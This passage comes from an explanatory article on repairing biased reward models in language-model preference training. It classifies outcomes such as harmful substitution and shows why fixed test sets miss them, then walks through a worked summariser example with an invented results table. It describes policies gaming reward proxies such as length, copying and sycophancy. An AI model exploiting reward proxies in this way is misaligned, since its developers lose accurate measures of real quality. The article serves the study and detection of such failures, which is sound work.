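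Length may be linked to sycophancy too. The researchers examined 14,375 responses by eight language models to Reddit posts by people whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter on average. This suggests that a length penalty could encourage sycophancy, but sycophancy did not change significantly in the training experiment.

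### Six possible outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues classify a repair by comparing two policies, one trained on the original reward and one on the repaired reward. They check whether true quality changed and whether any spurious feature other than the targeted one changed.

| True quality | Other spurious features stay the same | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
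| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

By this classification, the length penalty was a harmful substitution. Whether a repair succeeds can also depend on the data developers use to design it. For example, human labels and AI labels may lead to different estimates of length's effect on the score, and so to corrections of different sizes.

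The word "substitution" can mislead because the formal definition counts any change in another spurious feature, including a decrease. If a length penalty made answers shorter and less flattering, the drop in flattery would count as substitution, though few developers would mind it. The direction of a change therefore matters as much as whether it is classified as substitution.

### Why a fixed test set can't distinguish them

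Developers usually test a repair on a fixed set of responses. Lamparth and colleagues prove that success, contaminated success, harmful substitution and overcorrection can all produce identical results on such a set. This holds for any measure calculated from the set, even if the developers know the true quality of every response in it.

A small example adapted from their proof shows how. Summaries vary in length, confidence and faithfulness, and only faithfulness matters. The original score is the sum of all three, and the repair subtracts length. In the test set, the three properties are unrelated and vary by the same amount. The repair looks excellent on this set because the score no longer depends on length and its correlation with faithfulness rises from 0.58 to 0.71.

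What happens in training depends on the starting model's own summaries, in which the properties may well be related. Let $\Sigma$ be the table of their covariances, which are the same as correlations here because each property has a standard deviation of 1. If the properties are normally distributed around zero, the best policy for a score with weights $c$ multiplies the starting probabilities by $e^{c^\top y/\beta}$, where $y$ lists the three properties of a summary. This shifts their averages to $\Sigma c/\beta$. The repair changes the weight on length from 1 to 0, so compared with training on the original score, it changes the average of property $j$ by

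$$-\frac{\Sigma_{j,\text{length}}}{\beta}$$

Any property that accompanies length in the starting model's summaries therefore falls with it, and any property that accompanies brevity rises. With $\beta=1$, four starting models give four different outcomes:

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with faithfulness | Change in confidence | Change in faithfulness | Outcome |
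|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Every row uses the same reward model, repair and test set, so the test results are also the same. Harmful substitution occurs when the starting model's longer summaries tend to be more cautious and more faithful, perhaps because they keep the qualifications.

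The theorem shows that a benchmark can't certify a repair for every starting model, but a developer usually has one particular model in mind. If the test responses come from that model, the developer can estimate what training would do by weighting each response in proportion to $e^{\text{score}/\beta}$. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge this, but warn that the estimate is unreliable when training leads to outputs that the starting model rarely writes, which are the kind that over-optimisation tends to produce.

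A benchmark that checks only which response scores higher also cannot detect a change in the scale of the scores. Doubling every score leaves the rankings unchanged but has the same effect on training as halving $\beta$. Removing a feature usually changes the spread of the scores, so a repair can strengthen or weaken optimisation without affecting ranking accuracy.

### What measuring the trained policy adds

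Lamparth and colleagues also prove that developers can tell the outcomes apart if they measure true quality and the other spurious features in the policies trained before and after the repair. The theorem assumes that the scores and features are bounded, that no feature duplicates a combination of the others, and that each feature can vary while the others stay fixed. It also assumes that training reaches the best policy under the KL penalty and that developers have correctly listed the spurious features. The researchers extend the result to DPO.

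The proof is short because the theorem uses the same measurements that define the outcomes. In practice, the theorem is useful because it specifies what to measure. It doesn't make true quality easier to judge, and it covers only the features on the list. It also compares averages, so it would miss a policy that became overconfident on half of the posts and too cautious on the rest.

Testing for length bias across a dataset can miss a bias among responses to the same prompt. Lamparth and colleagues re-evaluated a published method that estimates how reward rises with length across a dataset and subtracts the trend. On a set of chatbot prompts, the method reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across five reward models. But best-of-n and the usual training methods compare responses to the same prompt. In those comparisons, the four newer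 reward models favoured shorter responses after the correction, and for three of them this bias was stronger than their original length bias in either direction. In one test, the accuracy of the chosen answers to mathematics problems fell by 3.6 points.

The researchers also surveyed 30 published works on reducing biases in preference training. None reported the evidence needed to show that a repair had succeeded without affecting another spurious feature. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, although for two of these, including Fein and colleagues' work, the fall appeared only in the new evaluation. Twelve others reported better quality after optimisation but did not report changes across a stated list of other features. The remaining 13 did not measure the change in quality after optimisation. The survey doesn't show that these repairs failed, and Fein and colleagues' method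 improved results for four of the five reward models.

### Checking the repaired summariser

After a repair, the developer of the fluent summariser should optimise against the old and new reward models from the same starting model and compare the summaries. Best-of-n is the easiest way to start. It depends only on how the reward model ranks summaries, so a change in the spread of the scores can't affect it. A short training run should follow, because the spread does affect training. Lamparth and colleagues recommend repeating the test with at least two starting models from different families.

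The developer then measures faithfulness, length, copying, confidence and fluency together, using the methods described earlier. In this invented result, each reward model chose the best of 64 summaries for each of 400 posts:

| Measure | Old reward model | Repaired reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful summaries | 78% | 86% |
| Average length (tokens) | 41 | 42 |
| Word pairs copied from the post | 47% | 68% |
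| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Fluency (1 to 5) | 4.7 | 4.3 |

The repair has reduced the emphasis on fluency, and faithfulness has risen by eight points, with a margin of error of about five. But copying has also increased sharply. Copied sentences are usually accurate, so the reward model may have replaced fluency with copying as a proxy for faithfulness. A developer who measured only fluency and faithfulness would miss this. To check for it, the developer can compare the faithfulness of old and new summaries that copy about the same amount. If the improvement disappears, it probably came from copying.

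More copying does not necessarily make a summary worse, so careful readers should also judge overall quality, including whether each summary covers the main points of the post. The two-token summaries in the AgreeSum experiment showed that faithfulness alone is not enough. If overall quality has risen, the repair is a contaminated success that the developer may accept. If it has fallen, the next step is to add pairs in which the summary with less copying is better, then repeat the whole check.

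Measuring several properties increases the risk of false alarms. With five independent measures, each tested at the usual 5% level, there is a 23% chance that at least one will appear to change when nothing has. Lamparth and colleagues accept this risk so that they miss fewer substitutions. A developer can repeat the test on new posts before acting on a small change.

The policy may also have moved to a proxy that is not in the table, so the developer should repeat the earlier open-ended checks, such as word counts and reading without a checklist, on the new summaries.
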